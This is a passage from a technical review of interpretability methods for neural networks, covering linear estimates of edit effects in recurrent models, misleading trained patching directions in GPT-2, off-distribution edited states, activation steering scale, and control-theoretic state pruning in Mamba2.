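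recovery = (e for the original run − e for the restart) / (e for the original run − e for the corrected run)

Recovery is 0 if the restart is no better than the original run and 1 if it is as good as the corrected run. Each of the nine checkpoints has two median recoveries, one for runs with changed contact and one for runs without. The 18 medians were between 0.74 and 1.03, and all but one were above 0.85.

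These results are compatible with the large values of E for the full correction. The restart test uses a linear estimate only up to step k, and the network computes everything afterwards, including any later collision. The test of E uses a linear estimate all the way from edit to output. High recovery shows that the transported state is close enough to be useful, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the outputs from one matrix.

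Recovery can be misleading when the correction barely improves on the original run, because the denominator is then small. The researchers therefore excluded these cases and required that at least 75% of all cases remain. The highest recovery, 1.03, came from a checkpoint that failed this requirement in runs without contact.

They also restarted from three control states. One used the correction with its sign reversed, another the correction for the same velocity change in the wrong disc, and the third a direction perpendicular to the correction. All three control edits had the same length at restart as the transported edit. They start from the same four-dimensional subspace as the correction, so they test its coefficients and not the choice of subspace. To pass, the transported edit had to beat each control in more than 75% of comparisons, with a statistically significant difference. Sixteen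 of the 18 groups met every requirement. The other two had high recovery but failed the requirements on specificity and on the number of usable cases.

The researchers excluded a tenth checkpoint from the test because, when they gave it the edited observation directly, only 192 of 256 runs without contact (75%) met their accuracy standards, and they required 80%. Excluding it is reasonable for studying transport, since its predictions under the edited observation were too poor to serve as a reference. But the rate that includes it, 7 of 10 checkpoints rather than 7 of 9, is a better estimate of how often the whole procedure works on a newly trained network. With so few checkpoints, the 95% interval for 7 of 10 runs from 40% to 89%.

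The main result also held when Chen and Liu replaced the world model's gated recurrent units with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose full state has 384 dimensions. Across the three LSTM checkpoints they trained, the transported share was 94% to 99.7% and recovery was 0.89 to 0.99. This test was easier in one respect, because they built each edit by projecting the true state difference onto a six-dimensional subspace instead of predicting it from the request. It also lacked the wrong-disc control. The environment and training data were the same, so the replication does not test whether the result holds for other tasks.

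### When one Jacobian is enough

Near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, every J(k) in the chain of Jacobians is almost the same matrix J, so the transported edit is approximately Jᵏδ(0). Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested this prediction in two networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by applying the same layers repeatedly until the state settles.

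They calculated J at each network's settled state and identified the slowest-decaying oscillation, which flipped back and forth along a line in one network and spiralled in a plane in the other. In a run that was already close to settling, they left that component alone, halved it once or removed it once, then let the network continue. The prediction matched the size and time course of the changes in the rest of the state, and how much sooner the state settled without the oscillation.

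Here the linear estimate matches the effect's calibrated size and trajectory, which Chen and Liu's single matrix did not do for the full correction. Park and Rusch chose states that had already entered the region where the linear approximation applies, so their result shows that such a region exists but not how often a network is in it. They also measured the hidden state, and removing the component did not change the network's answer.

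Earlier in a run, the same kind of motion did affect the answer. Park and Rusch halved the back-and-forth component of every update from a chosen step onwards. When they started before the answer had stabilized, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 13.1). They found no clear effect when they started after the answer had stabilized, or when they instead removed a similar amount of activity along a direction that did not oscillate. Estimating only near the fixed point would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that this motion was irrelevant to the answer throughout the run.

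### What happens when a test uses one fixed subspace

Many inside and outside tests use a single estimate of the subspace at every step. Chen and Liu's measurements suggest two ways this can give the wrong answer.

Suppose an experimenter makes the correction and then, at every later step, resets everything outside the original four directions to its value in the unedited run. The first reset would delete between 86% and 99% of the squared correction, so the disc would probably return to its old course. The experimenter might then conclude that the four directions were not sufficient, although a single edit along them had worked. If the experimenter instead waited one step and reset only the component along the four directions, this would delete less than 14% of the squared correction. The disc would probably keep its new course, and the four directions would seem unnecessary.

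The three-coordinate example shows the first mistake. If the experimenter pushes coordinate 2 once and then resets coordinates 1 and 3 at every step, the output never changes, because the push can affect the output only through coordinate 1.

A fixed subspace is safe for outside edits if changes outside it always stay outside. With P as the projection onto the subspace, the condition is

P J(k) (I − P) = 0 at every step k

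In a linear system, the condition holds when the subspace contains every direction that can affect the output. Coordinates 1 and 2 of the example form such a subspace, since perturbing coordinate 3 never changes them. Reducing the subspace's rank usually breaks the condition by leaving out weaker relevant directions, and in a nonlinear network the Jacobians also change from state to state.

The edit can also change which directions matter. Chen and Liu compared the leading directions of R before and after the correction, at the same time step. They measured overlap by the mean squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide. The medians ranged from 0.765 to 0.983, so the subspace estimated for the original state approximated the corrected state's subspace well but imperfectly.

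This is consistent with Liu and Chen's earlier finding that a subspace fitted at one step also worked at nearby steps, because they made each edit at the step where they tested it. The directions through which a new edit can enter may change little from step to step, even though an edit moves away from them after it enters. An experimenter can therefore use a fixed subspace for single edits at nearby steps. To remove or preserve an earlier edit at a later step, the experimenter needs the transported subspace for that run or a new estimate.

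### Finding where a linear estimate stops working

The most direct way to find the limit of a linear estimate is to plot a dose-response curve. The experimenter applies 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of an edit from the same state, with the same later inputs, and divides each output change by the dose. If the response is linear, these ratios are equal. In the tanh example, with a full edit of 1, they are 1.97, 1.85, 1.52 and 0.96, so the linear estimate is within about 10% of the actual change up to a quarter of the edit, but about twice the actual change at the full edit. It helps to include negative doses too, because they reveal curvature that averaging over opposite pushes hides. For a recurrent network, the experimenter can draw a separate curve for each later step, since an edit's effect may be linear at first and nonlinear after a collision.

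The curve requires only ordinary runs of the network, but it doesn't show whether better derivatives would fix the prediction. Re-estimating R along the path does. If R(γ) is the response matrix after a fraction γ of the edit δ, then the total output change is exactly

a = ∫ R(γ)δ dγ, from γ = 0 to γ = 1

In the tanh example, using the initial slope for the whole step predicts a change of 2, but the true change is 0.964. Updating the slope at five evenly spaced points, starting from h = 0, gives 1.15, and updating it at ten gives 1.06.

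Chen and Liu calculated R(γ)δ at 33 points along their full correction and added up the results with a standard integration rule. The median error was at most 4 millionths of the actual change. The derivatives were therefore correct at each point, and the single linear prediction failed because the derivatives changed along the correction. If the calculation is right, the sum has to match the actual change for any smooth network, so the match isn't evidence for a particular subspace.

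Language models have too many components to test each one this way, so researchers often estimate the effects from one gradient. The usual method, attribution patching, predicts the effect of replacing a component's activity with its value from another run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares these predictions with real replacements on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

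They then tried adding the curvature of the output along the edit, using second derivatives calculated either once or at each of five points along the path. The table compares these results with those from ten gradients along the path and no second derivatives.

| Model and task | One gradient | Curvature added once | Curvature at five points | Ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
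| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |

In GPT-2, re-estimation removed most of the error. In Pythia-410M, adding the curvature once made the prediction much worse, because the edit was so large that the curvature at its start was misleading. Zhang and Wang prove that if the output is smooth enough, the bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K², where K is the number of points on the path.

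With enough points, the error should therefore approach zero. In the Gemma example, the error stopped at about 41% with each of two ways of following the path. This suggests that much of the remaining error has another source, such as a mismatch between the quantity predicted and the one measured.

Zhang and Wang also propose a score for predicting large errors before anyone makes the replacement. It is the size of the curvature term divided by that of the linear prediction. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose prediction was off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged were that far off. The score can also miss a large error. In the tanh example, the second derivative at h = 0 is zero, so the score is zero for a step of 1, even though the prediction is more than twice the actual change. Only a measurement or derivative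 further along the path would reveal the error.

A linear estimate of a large replacement's effect is likely to be more accurate when little computation follows the replacement. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied replacements in the last hidden vector of language models, which is followed only by a normalization, the final readout and, in Gemma-2, a cap on the output scores. In models without a cap, on tasks with two possible answers, the gradient pointed in almost exactly the same direction for every pair of inputs. From the angle between that direction and the average change in the hidden vector, they could predict, before any training, the largest effect that replacing the vector along one direction could have.

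## Can an intervention change the output by a route the network does not use?

An edit can reliably change the output as intended, even on new inputs, by moving the state in a direction that inputs alone never move it. The estimated subspace behind the edit then predicts the effects of edits but misdescribes how the network normally produces its output. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where researchers often train a direction until patching along it has the effect they want.

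### A network that copies its input

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small network that copies a number. The network takes an input x and computes the state (x, 0, x). Its readout weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The third coordinate carries the input to the output. The first also holds a copy of the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

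Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate. The two states differ by (2, 0, 2). The component of this difference along v has length √2, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1, 0) to the base state:

(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1)

The output is now 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, which is the source run's output. The patched output matches the source output for any pair of inputs, because the patch transfers part of the difference between the runs from the first coordinate to the second, where it affects the output.

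Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". In control theory terms, which they do not use, the first is controllable but not observable, and the second is observable but not controllable. A test should therefore check both properties separately for each part of a direction, because v as a whole has both. If x has unit variance, the state's variance along v is 1/2, and a unit push along v changes the squared output by 2. For the third coordinate, both numbers are 1. A score that multiplies the two numbers would therefore be the same for v as for the coordinate that carries the signal.

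Comparing edits inside and outside the subspace doesn't reveal the problem either. Patching everything perpendicular to v gives the state (2, −1, 3), and the output stays at 1. The inside patch transfers the whole effect and the outside patch transfers none of it, so v passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests. The inside patch also isn't unusually large, since it is only half as long as the natural difference between the two states.

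### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 Small, a language model. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to determine which name the model outputs. It also found that the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, a block of neurons, contributes very little.

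The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model behave as if the input had been different, in this case as if the two names had been in the other order. They trained one direction in the MLP's 3,072 activations and another just after layer 8 in the residual stream, the hidden vector that passes from layer to layer.

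They then split each direction into a part that can affect later computation and a part that can't. The split is exact for the MLP because its activations affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect later computation, so there they counted only the 192 dimensions that three of the name-choosing heads respond to as the part that has an effect.

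The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, which was about 33 to 1 before patching. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% it is reversed.

| Patch | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its part that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
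| Its remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, the trained direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed a part of it that has no effect by itself. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Both results fit the pattern of the copying network. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference. The trained direction there also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the separately computed direction to which the name-choosing heads are most sensitive.

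Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. So the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP learned.

They found the same pattern when they changed facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, such as by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Trained directions in the MLPs changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ineffective part of each direction or patched the whole MLP activation. They argue that this explains an earlier puzzling finding that editing a layer's weights can change a fact the layer does not seem to store.

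### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept the algebra but reject the label.

Their main argument applies the splitting test to the third coordinate of the copying network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) parallel to the readout weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

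This result depends on whether the experimenter rescales the part (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1. The part is shorter than that, and a patch's effect grows with the square of the part's length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss completely. The table gives the effect of each direction's relevant part as a share of the direction's full effect.

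| Direction | Original length | Rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Third coordinate | 20% | 100% |
| v | 40% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the test flags the correct direction more strongly than v, and with rescaling it flags neither. The test can't separate them because, with a single output, only one direction is relevant. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, where up to 768 dimensions are relevant. But there too, as Wu and colleagues argue, natural activity varies along directions that don't affect later computation, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ineffective part. A drop after removing that part is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

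Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally answers 91.6% correctly. They report rates of around 85% in their own work with DAS, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the choice of name, so one that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The objection is also weaker against the experiments on facts, where the patches did change the answer.

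The hardest question is whether the MLP contains two real signals that cancel. Patching 3 into 1 in the copying network changes the output by +2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, by −2 along (1, −1, 0)/√2 and by +2 along the third coordinate. So one can describe the network as computing x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues concede that in rotated coordinates v plays the role of the ordinary signal. No patching experiment can distinguish these descriptions, because they describe the same network.

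Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely in real models. They argue that a direction like the one in GPT-2 should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and that it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part. Wu and colleagues would regard confirmed cases as "latent causal structure". The two sides largely agree about what the edits do, but differ on whether an account of the network should include things it can do but that its inputs never make it do. Someone who wants to control the network needs to know about these unused abilities, but an explanation of its ordinary behaviour should leave them out, or at least describe them separately.

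### States that no input produces

No input to the copying network can produce the edited state (2, 1, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that interventions often create such states. For example, if a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching coordinates in every combination eventually produces a state outside almost any natural set, unless the set is a box aligned with the coordinates. In tests of three common methods, including DAS, edited states differed from natural ones more than samples of natural states differed from each other.

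Grant and colleagues regard a departure from the natural states as harmless if it does not affect the computation that a claim is about. Patching the third coordinate of the copying network gives (1, 0, 3), which is also unnatural, but it differs from the source state (3, 0, 3) only in a coordinate with no effect. The state (2, 1, 1) gives the right output, so it is harmless for a claim about outputs, but it is misleading evidence about which coordinate normally carries the signal. Distance from the natural states does not determine whether a departure is harmful, since (1, 0, 3) is 1.41 from the nearest natural state and (2, 1, 1) is only 1.22 away.

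A departure is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a network has three hidden units that stay at zero until their input exceeds a threshold, and it answers "class A" if any unit is active. One natural A state activates the first unit and another activates the second. The two natural B states activate none, and no natural state activates the third. Adding the difference between the class averages to each B state makes the network answer A. One edited state activates the first unit, as a natural A state can, but the other activates only the third. An experimenter who recorded only the answers would count both edits as evidence for the normal mechanism.

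An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra input that represents context. After the edit that activates the third unit, the network answers C when the context input exceeds 0.75, whereas no value below 1 would produce that answer without the edit. An experimenter who tested only low values would see class A every time and miss the change.

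A proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited state and an average of natural states that have the values the edit should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought edited states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, replacing the usual training objective with a version of the penalty reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either objective. Directions trained this way also worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

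Grant and colleagues warn that bringing edited states closer to natural ones may still leave a hidden pathway active, and they have no general method for recognizing harmful cases. Their example also suggests that an average is a doubtful target when a class contains several kinds of state. The average of the example's two natural A states activates none of the three units, so the network would classify it as B.

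### Whole-state patching as a reference

Patching along a trained direction can change the output more than patching the whole state, as it did for both GPT-2 directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain when this happens and propose comparing every such effect with the effect of whole-state patching, which involves no fitting.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. To first order, patching along a unit vector d changes the output by

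(w·d)(d·Δ)

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, the first-order effect of patching the whole state. In the copying network, for example, the three effects of +2, −2 and +2 sum to the whole-state effect of 2. Patching one part therefore has a larger effect than patching the whole state exactly when the other parts together move the output back. This can happen even if the part doesn't isolate a variable more cleanly.

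For one pair of runs, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ. If θ is the angle between them and is less than 90 degrees, the ratio of this largest effect to the whole-state effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the copying network, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is 2.08, so patching 3 into 1 along the halfway direction gives an output of 5.16, well above what either input produces. In the language models Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, the median angle at the last hidden vector was 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers. The formula gives a ratio of about 3.3 for that angle.

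The usual training objective favours such directions. DAS normally minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it rewards a patch even for exceeding the effect of switching the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this objective with a squared error that penalizes any departure from that effect. They trained DAS with each objective, from the same random starting directions, in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

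At the last hidden vector, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. Directions trained with squared error differed from the effect of switching the input by a median of 3.0%. The excess with cross-entropy remained on new examples from the same templates, because it reflects a shift that all the examples share.

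At the earlier layers mapped in six smaller models, a single location usually carries only part of the effect. Directions trained with cross-entropy had significantly larger effects than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Directions trained with squared error still exceeded the whole-state effect at most of these locations when the target was the effect of switching the whole input. When the target was the location's own whole-state effect, the trained directions had effects close to it.

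That last result follows partly from the training, since a method trained to reach a target value will usually come close to it. It still shows that the size of a trained effect depends heavily on the target, so the corrected effect isn't an independent measurement of the network.

Patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when the direction isn't trained. Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched along the average state difference and the average gradient. Summed over locations, these patches had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of whole-state patching, while patching along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The excess comes from the choice of direction, and optimizing for larger effects tends to select directions that produce it.

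### A three-step check on trained effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever someone reports the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same location, both alone and together with one other region of the input at the same layer. Use the larger contribution as the reference and report its uncertainty.
2. Divide the trained effect by the reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the chosen direction and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the location.
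3. If the trained direction has a clear effect and the reference does not, do not conclude that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the patch while holding the model's attention weights at their base-run values. In one example, a small Qwen model judged whether a movie review was positive. Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had about 10% of the effect of switching the review. Patching along a trained direction had 86% of that effect, but only 9% when the attention weights were held fixed. Most of the direction's effect therefore depended on changes in attention that whole-state patching barely produced.

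At 4,300 of the 18,221 locations, the trained direction changed the output even though whole-state patching had no clear positive effect. These changes were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the input.

Because the check compares the sizes of effects, it can miss a misleading direction whose effect has the right size. The direction v in the copying network, for example, passes with a ratio of exactly 1. A high ratio doesn't prove that a direction is useless. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than whole-state patching (140.7% against 123.6%). A ratio below 1 is no evidence against a direction, because the direction's effect may also depend on changes in another region.

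The reference includes at most one other region, so it misses effects that need three or more regions together. Patching only some locations also mixes two runs, which can exaggerate an effect. In Pythia-410M, copying the whole state at two words of a review had about 120% of the effect of switching the entire input.

### Steering beyond the natural scale

Researchers who steer a model usually tune the steering vector's length for the strongest useful effect, so the vector may be much longer than any change the inputs cause. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the two lengths for "function vectors", which are built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task.

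Qwen had to convert verbs from present to past, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. The researchers started with prompts whose examples had wrong answers, then edited the hidden vector at the last token to restore correct behaviour. As a reference, they replaced this vector at the chosen layer and every later layer with its value from a correct prompt. Because this includes the last layer, the replacement reproduces the correct prompt's output.

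The table gives each edit's effect as a fraction of that reference, averaged over 64 new prompts per model.

| Edit at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state with the correct prompt's | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at its tuned length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Restoring the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer had almost no effect, so the tuned vectors can't have worked that way.

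The natural state at that layer may matter in combination with other parts of the model. After the one-layer patch, later layers could still use the wrong examples elsewhere in the prompt. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how often such a mismatch occurs.

The effect was specific to the vector's direction in Llama, but much less so in Qwen. In Qwen, three other directions based on the model's activity, scaled to the same length, had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than the intended vector's. Further tests in both models found no sign that adding the vector created a lasting task state. When the researchers subtracted the vector a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared.

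They contrast this with an edit that later computation does use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit inside the model, within a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the written text unchanged.

The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of held-out cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. With random edits of the same rank or edits outside the subspace, it did so in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed as the rules required, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

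A function vector produced the target state in 64% of held-out cases under the first set of rules, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, compared with the 0.4% expected of a random vector. The two edits would look similar if judged only by the next answer. Changing the next operation is therefore a useful test whenever the experimenter knows what the network should do with the edited value.

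### What carries over to recurrent networks

The algebra of disconnected and dormant directions also applies to recurrent networks. A recurrent direction is disconnected only if it affects no output within the horizon, so checking the immediate readout is not enough.

The measured sizes of the excesses don't carry over to ordinary recurrent networks, which have no attention weights. Across the earlier layers that Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped, fixing the attention weights removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. The gates in recurrent networks also multiply one signal by another and might create similar routes, but these experiments did not test that.

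Whole-state patching is a cleaner reference in a recurrent network than in a transformer, where patching one token's state leaves the other tokens' states unchanged. A recurrent network's complete state and later inputs determine all its later outputs, so if both runs receive the same inputs after the patch, the patched run reproduces the source run's outputs exactly. The experimenter has to copy everything the network carries forward, including both state vectors of an LSTM. If the network controls an environment, copying its state alone is not enough, because the environment may also differ between the runs.

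The maze experiments in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* included this reference. The whole solved state and the part of it inside the estimated subspace gave the same typical settling time, so the subspace showed no sign of an excess effect. The copying network shows that a direction can be misleading even when it has an equal effect and passes both tests. That seems less likely here, because the researchers chose the subspace by correlating states with paths and did not train it to change the settling time, and nothing in that procedure favours adding a dormant direction.

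Liu and Chen took the four directions for redirecting a disc from differences in the network's state caused by changes in its observations. Inputs therefore move the state along all four directions, so none can be completely dormant. A particular correction could still combine them in a way that no observation would. Liu and Chen point out that an immediate change in output would not show that a recurrent network can sustain the altered future. Their network did sustain it after a single correction, but this doesn't establish that the network normally stores velocity in the same way.

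For the linear core of a state-space model, the experimenter first keeps only the directions that inputs can reach, then removes those that never affect the output. The result doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the copying network, this leaves the single direction (1, 0, 1), and patching 3 into 1 along it gives (3, 0, 3), which is the source run's state. The procedure is less exact in a nonlinear network, where the states that inputs reach usually form a curved set. A flat subspace fitted to that set will also contain states that no input produces.

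## Do control-theoretic scores predict what removing states does to a state-space model?

Scores that combine how strongly inputs drive a state with how strongly the output depends on it predict fairly well which states can be removed with little harm. In the selective state-space model Mamba2, removing the half of the states with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23, while removing a random half raised it to 17.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. The evidence for other scores is weaker, because researchers either kept training the model after removing states or never removed any.

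### Pruning as an intervention

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. Deleting a state channel, one coordinate of the hidden state, has the same effect as ablating it to zero at every step of every run. If a score marks the channel as irrelevant, deleting it should hardly change the output. Researchers usually prune for speed, but the accuracy they report afterwards also tests the score, sometimes on models with billions of parameters.

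Pruning a channel removes only its usual activity, so a channel that inputs rarely drive can seem irrelevant even if the output is very sensitive to it. Such a channel still belongs to the output-relevant subspace, and steering along it would change the output. Pruning only the low-scoring channels also reveals little about the high-scoring ones. Further training after pruning can repair the damage, in which case the final accuracy doesn't measure the effect of pruning alone.

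### Balanced truncation and its error bound

For a stable linear system, control engineers can remove states with a guarantee. Their method, balanced truncation, starts by changing coordinates so that the controllability and observability Gramians become the same diagonal matrix. The diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. Each new coordinate is then as easy to drive as it is visible in the output. The engineer keeps the first r coordinates and deletes the rest. Chahine and colleagues give the classical bound, which in terms of lengths over a whole sequence is

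‖output error‖ ≤ 2(σ₍ᵣ₊₁₎ + … + σₙ) ‖input‖

when both systems start from a zero state. The bound holds for every possible input sequence, which no finite number of test runs could establish.

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the input feeds only coordinate 2. The Hankel singular values are then 15.4, 3.0 and 0, and deleting the state with the zero does not change the output. If the engineer keeps just one state, the error is at most 6.0 times the length of the input. This bound is fairly tight, since the actual worst-case error is about 5.2 times the length of the input. For comparison, the original system's output can be up to 25 times as long as its input.

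The one state that remains is a weighted sum of coordinates 1 and 2. Deleting either coordinate instead would make the output zero, because the input enters through coordinate 2 and the readout uses only coordinate 1. So the system can do reasonably well with one state, but only if that state combines the two coordinates.

### Why the bound does not cover a whole network

Because the matrices of a selective model such as Mamba change with the input, no single pair of Gramians describes the system. Chahine and colleagues point out that finding a pair that satisfies the required inequalities for all inputs takes a lot of computation, and that such a pair may not exist. They propose averaging the matrices over inputs and balancing the average system instead. The average system may be unstable, and a bound for it is not a bound for any actual run. Readouts of opposite sign can also cancel in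 the average, as they do in a mean Jacobian.

In Mamba, many parallel recurrences in a layer share input and output matrices, so balancing one recurrence separately would break that sharing.

Even when the matrices are fixed, the bound covers only the linear core of one layer, and the gates, normalization and layers that follow can amplify an error. The bound does not apply, even for a linear system, to methods that delete channels in their original coordinates, as most pruning does.

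### Removing states from Mamba2

*GHOST* replaces the guarantee with measurements. The main experiments use a Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and 48 layers, each with 128 state channels. For controllability, the method uses the covariance of the hidden state, which for one channel reduces to its squared activity H². For observability, it takes half the squared output as an "energy" and computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with respect to the state. The immediate output is the sum of each channel's activity times its readout C, so the Hessian entry for one channel is C². The score for channel i is

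Sᵢ = √(average of Σₜ Hᵢ(t)² Cᵢ(t)²)

where the sum runs over time steps and the average over texts and the parallel parts of the layer. The product imitates the Hankel singular values.

A score that uses only the immediate readout can miss the delayed effect of a one-time change to the state, but this matters much less for permanent removal. State channels within a Mamba2 layer don't feed each other, so deleting channel i removes exactly Hᵢ(t)Cᵢ(t) from the layer's output at each step. The score sums the squares of these losses, so for one channel it is close to a direct measurement of the damage to that layer's output. How the damage from many channels combines, and how much of it reaches the model's predictions, remains uncertain.

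The researchers scored the channels on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They pruned the layers in order and scored each one on the activity from the layers already pruned. They did not retrain the model to repair the damage. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText-2 after removal. The full model's perplexity is 13.17.

| States ranked by | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
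|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and readout combined | 13.24 | 13.51 | 14.23 | 16.16 | 25.07 |
| Activity alone | 13.26 | 13.64 | 14.56 | 16.71 | 2,158 |
| Readout alone | 13.37 | 14.23 | 16.16 | 19.83 | 33.12 |
| Gradient of the loss | 13.18 | 13.26 | 13.94 | 4,255 | 4,690 |
| Chance | 13.52 | 15.04 | 17.77 | 30.14 | 64.21 |
| Size of the weights | 427.7 | 22.39 | 29.34 | 39.96 | 69.49 |

The combined score beat random removal at every removal level, most clearly from 50% up. Ranking by activity alone did nearly as well up to 70%, so in this model the output depends mostly on the directions with large activity. Including the readout made a decisive difference only at 90%, where ranking by activity alone failed completely.

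Choosing which states to remove by the size of their weights worked worse than choosing at random. The researchers explain this with a plot of all 6,144 states in the model, in which states with larger weights were not generally more active. Some states with small weights were very active, and some with large weights were nearly inactive.

The gradient method, which estimates how much the loss would change if a state were removed, did slightly better than the combined score with up to 50% of states removed, but its performance collapsed at 70%. The researchers computed the gradient scores once, before removing anything, but recomputed the combined scores after each layer. A fair comparison would recompute both, so this result does not show that gradients are a worse guide.

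The random baseline also comes from a single random seed, and its results vary widely between models. Removing half the states at random gave a perplexity of 17.77 in the model with 1.3 billion parameters but 5,197 in one with 780 million. Several random draws per model would show how unusual the second figure is. Removing states by the combined score gave much steadier results, raising perplexity by 12% in the smallest of five models (130 million parameters) and by 6% in the largest (2.7 billion).

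### Other text lengths and tasks

The control-theoretic scores also worked well on texts longer than those used to compute them. When the researchers scored states on sequences of 128 tokens and tested the pruned model on sequences of 2,048, perplexity was 14.27, almost the same as when they scored states on the full length. Pruning with the gradient method gave a perplexity of 1,613 in the same test.

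*GHOST* also reports tests on writing code and answering elementary maths questions, with the states scored on Wikipedia text and half of them removed. These tests are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the combined score generalizes better than the alternatives. The full model solved only 6.7% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the coding benchmark. The reported percentages correspond to 11 problems solved by the full model, 9 after pruning by the combined score, 8 after pruning by gradients and 7 after random pruning. On the maths questions, which offer four answers, every version of the model scored between 21% and 26%, about what guessing would give. Pruning by weight size, the worst method on ordinary text, tied for the best maths score.

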